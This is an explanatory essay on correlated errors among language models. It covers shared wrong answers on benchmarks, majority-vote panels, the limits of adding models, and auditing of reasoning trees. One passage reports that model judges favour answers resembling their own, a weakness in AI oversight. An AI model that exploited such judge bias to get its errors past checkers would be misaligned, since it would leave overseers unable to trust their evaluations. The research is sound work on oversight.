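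Different models are only a rough substitute for distinct people. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, so models from rival companies may have more in common than two people from the same village. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. Panels of models may therefore understate how much distinct people would help. Most of the tests also use questions with an answer key, which makes errors easy to count but leaves out questions like the one about the moles.

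If one model learns to imitate both Nora and Omar, it may make the same guess for both when it doesn't know how either would answer. A tree that mixes the two imitations would then contain shared errors that the real Nora and Omar don't have.

### How often models share a wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models.

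| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

(Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options.)

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would agree more often than chance. Shared training may therefore not explain all of the agreement.

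Models shared more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The figure is about 74 percent for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

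Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones would agree, so a similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracies. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Both research groups drew on the Hugging Face leaderboard, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems.

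The trend might arise because accurate models miss only the hardest questions, but Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Faulty answer keys could also explain it, since good models that agree on the right answer will seem to share an error if the key is wrong. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared 12 models on 3,076 medical questions. All 12 missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models gave the same answer. The researchers had a newer model check the keys, and it rated 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

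Agreement on wrong answers was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, such as one about a government resolution whose text the models never received. But there were only five questions that every model got wrong, so unfair questions cannot explain most of the agreement.

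### Models that check other models

Shared errors also matter when one model checks another's work, as each node in a tree must check the reports it receives. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because their wrong answers passed whenever the key contained the same mistake, while more accurate models scored too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong.

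Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 percent, against 51 percent for Llama). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A copy of Nora who checks another copy's reasoning is an extreme case of such a judge.

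Differences between models also seem to help when one trains another. In a second experiment by Goel and colleagues, a small model labeled examples, and a larger model learned from the labels. The larger model's accuracy rose by 7.4 points, although the small one had started only 4.1 points ahead of it. The gains were greater on tasks where the two models were less alike. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, because they could not make a model less similar without changing its abilities. If the differences did cause the gains, that is a concern for iterated amplification, where an agent learns from a group of its own copies. The copies can teach the agent something by dividing up questions, but they all share its background.

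### Right answers that a panel cannot pick out

Manrique and colleagues also had their 15 models vote. The average in the table comes from the accuracies they report for each model.

| Colombian law questions | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority of 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

The researchers concluded that voting does not help, because four of the models did better than the majority vote. But someone who had to pick a model without knowing which was best would gain almost ten points by taking the vote instead.

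Weak members lowered the majority's score, but their weakness alone does not explain how low it was. If the same 15 models had made their errors independently, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The weak members lowered the score so much because their errors tend to coincide.

Manrique and colleagues give the models too much credit when they take the last row to mean that the models collectively "know" the answer to almost every question. A panel can include the right answer without any member having a good reason for choosing it. Each question has four options, so at least one of 15 people choosing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

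Moving down the table from the majority to the best model requires knowing which model is best overall, which anyone can learn by testing the models on questions with known answers. Going further requires recognizing, for each question, when the best model is wrong and which of the others is right. Suppose 14 models choose option B and one chooses C. The dissenter may be drawing on a recent court ruling, or it may be the weakest model on the panel. The votes look the same in both cases. Someone who looks up the ruling can settle the question, but the answer then comes from the ruling, and the panel's votes only helped that person decide where to look.

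The problem persists with newer models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical test, which included a model released in July 2026, the majority answer of the 12 models was right 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for the best single model. The best of all possible committees, picked with hindsight, had four models and scored 89.4 percent, at about three times the cost of the best single model. No committee drawn from the six smaller models beat the best of those six.

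In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best committee of five models scored 92.5 percent on 359 multiple-choice questions, and the best single model scored 90.0 percent. One of the five had only 0.8 billion parameters, so a weak member can occasionally contribute useful votes. But the researchers chose this committee using the same questions they scored it on. With enough combinations, some will do well by luck, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

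### Where mixed panels win

Mixed panels have done much better in competition mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested models on the 30 problems of AIME-2024, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The most common of 32 answers from one model, Qwen3-235B, was correct on 43.3 percent of the problems. When Qwen3-235B and three models by other developers gave one answer each, the most common answer was correct on 70.0 percent.

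Part of that gain came from adding stronger models, since the panel did even better without Qwen3-235B. In a fairer comparison, Liu resampled each of the four models and averaged the results, so that the mixed panels and the panels of copies had members of equal accuracy. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME-2024, but the difference almost disappeared on the following year's competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the AIME figures are rough because each competition has only 30 problems.

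Liu also found that the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. By the formula for the effective number of voters, a panel of models from different families, however large, would be equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent voters, compared with at most about 1.5 for copies of one model.

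Voting suits mathematics because wrong answers can differ from one another. A model that makes a mistake on an AIME problem may arrive at any of hundreds of numbers, so two matching answers are a good sign that the answer is correct.

Even when many different answers are possible, a shared habit may lead models to the same one. On 6 of the 198 GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of these were marking errors, but the other four were real mistakes. In one, every model gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 percent of the time on a set of 500 mathematics problems but only 77 percent of the time on GPQA. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

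In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies of a single model, but that no mixture beat the most accurate model.

### Why adding models stops helping

A simple model of correlated errors shows how much a very large panel can achieve. Suppose that each question exerts a common pull U on all the models, and that each model also has a private pull ξ. Both follow a standard bell curve. Their combined effect on one model is:

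Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

A model gives a wrong answer if Z falls below a threshold t, set so that each model is wrong with probability ε. The correlation between the pulls on two models is ρ, which is different from r, the correlation between whether one model is wrong and whether the other is.

In a very large panel, the private pulls cancel and only the common one matters. Most of the models are wrong whenever √ρ × U is below t, so the majority's error rate approaches:

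error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that under these assumptions no other way of combining the votes can get below this floor. The next table applies the formula to models that are each wrong 20 percent of the time.

| Correlation ρ between the pulls | Error rate of a very large panel |
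|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

To find out where real models fall in this table, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on questions such as whether a program was correct or whether evidence supported a claim. Open-weight models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. Repeated answers from one model had a median ρ of 1.00, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than a single answer.

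A panel of different models can therefore have a lower error rate than a single model, but not one close to zero. The correlations also varied widely between pairs of models, so the choice of models can matter much more than the number of them. Li and Hai calculate that if each model is right 80 percent of the time, a very large panel would keep between 21 and 90 percent of a single model's error, depending on where the correlation falls within the usual range.

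### Choosing less similar members

If errors were independent, the best panel of five would be the five most accurate models. Turkmen and colleagues proved this, then looked for a better rule for models whose errors are correlated. Their method starts with the most accurate model. At each step it adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. Even a very accurate model adds little if its answers repeat what the panel already has.

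One study tested a method for choosing panels from 12 models, using medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. The five most accurate models had a combined error rate of 17.0 percent, about the same as the best model alone. Four of the five came from OpenAI and tended to make the same mistakes. The five models chosen by the method came from four developers and had a combined error rate of 16.3 percent. On general-knowledge questions, the best panel of six had an error rate of 14.1 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for the six most accurate models.

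These gains are small. Selecting dissimilar models without enough regard for accuracy did worse than either approach, because it brought in models that were right only about two-thirds of the time.

To find models that make different mistakes, it is safer to measure their shared errors directly than to rely on company names. In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, the errors of OpenAI's models were much more highly correlated with each other than with those of other companies' models. But *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models trained from the same original model shared wrong answers 42.0 percent of the time, and unrelated pairs 43.9 percent. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of belonging to the same family after they controlled for ability.

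Measuring this requires questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues used 80 percent of their questions to choose the panel and the other 20 percent to test it. The club has no such questions about the moles, so it could see which models disagree but not which add information.

### Comparing reasoning instead of counting votes

A vote uses only the final answers and throws away the reasoning behind them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system called AgentAuditor that uses the reasoning instead. It splits each model's solution into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. The result is a tree in which solutions run together for as long as they agree and branch where they first differ. (This tree holds solutions to one question, whereas the tree in HCH holds subquestions.)

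At each fork, another model acts as an auditor. It reads the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. It repeats this until it reaches a final answer. The auditor does not have to solve the problem or read every solution in full. In one example, most of the solutions agreed on a wrong answer to a problem about pizzas. The auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for different sizes of pizza, and another that counted a guest who was not in the problem.

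An auditor might just follow the majority, so the researchers trained theirs on forks where one branch led to a right answer and another to a wrong one. The right branch had more solutions in some forks and fewer in others, so the auditor could not learn to rely on how many solutions took each branch.

Across four ways of organizing the models and four sets of questions, auditing was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than majority voting. The next table shows how auditing did on two sets of mathematics problems when the majority was right and when it was wrong.

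| Situation | Majority vote | Auditing, grade-school problems | Auditing, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Majority wrong, some minority right | 0% | 65% | 82% |

Voting can never solve the case in the second row, which is also where a tree of copies gains most from passing arguments along. In some tests, all members of a team ran on the same underlying model, so they were close to copies, and auditing still improved on the vote. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller for more capable models. On the grade-school problems, when the models debated before answering, auditing added 3.7 points for the weakest model tested and 0.4 for the strongest.

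Auditing helps only if the solutions differ somewhere and the auditor can tell which branch is better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can do little if every solution contains the same mistake. If a hundred copies of Nora all treat the returned wallet as a trick, their reasoning never forks at that step, so no auditor would examine it. If one copy takes the wallet as a sign of honesty, there is a fork, but an auditor who is also a copy of Nora would probably choose the suspicious branch. An auditor who doesn't share Nora's prejudices might choose better, but someone would first have to find that auditor.
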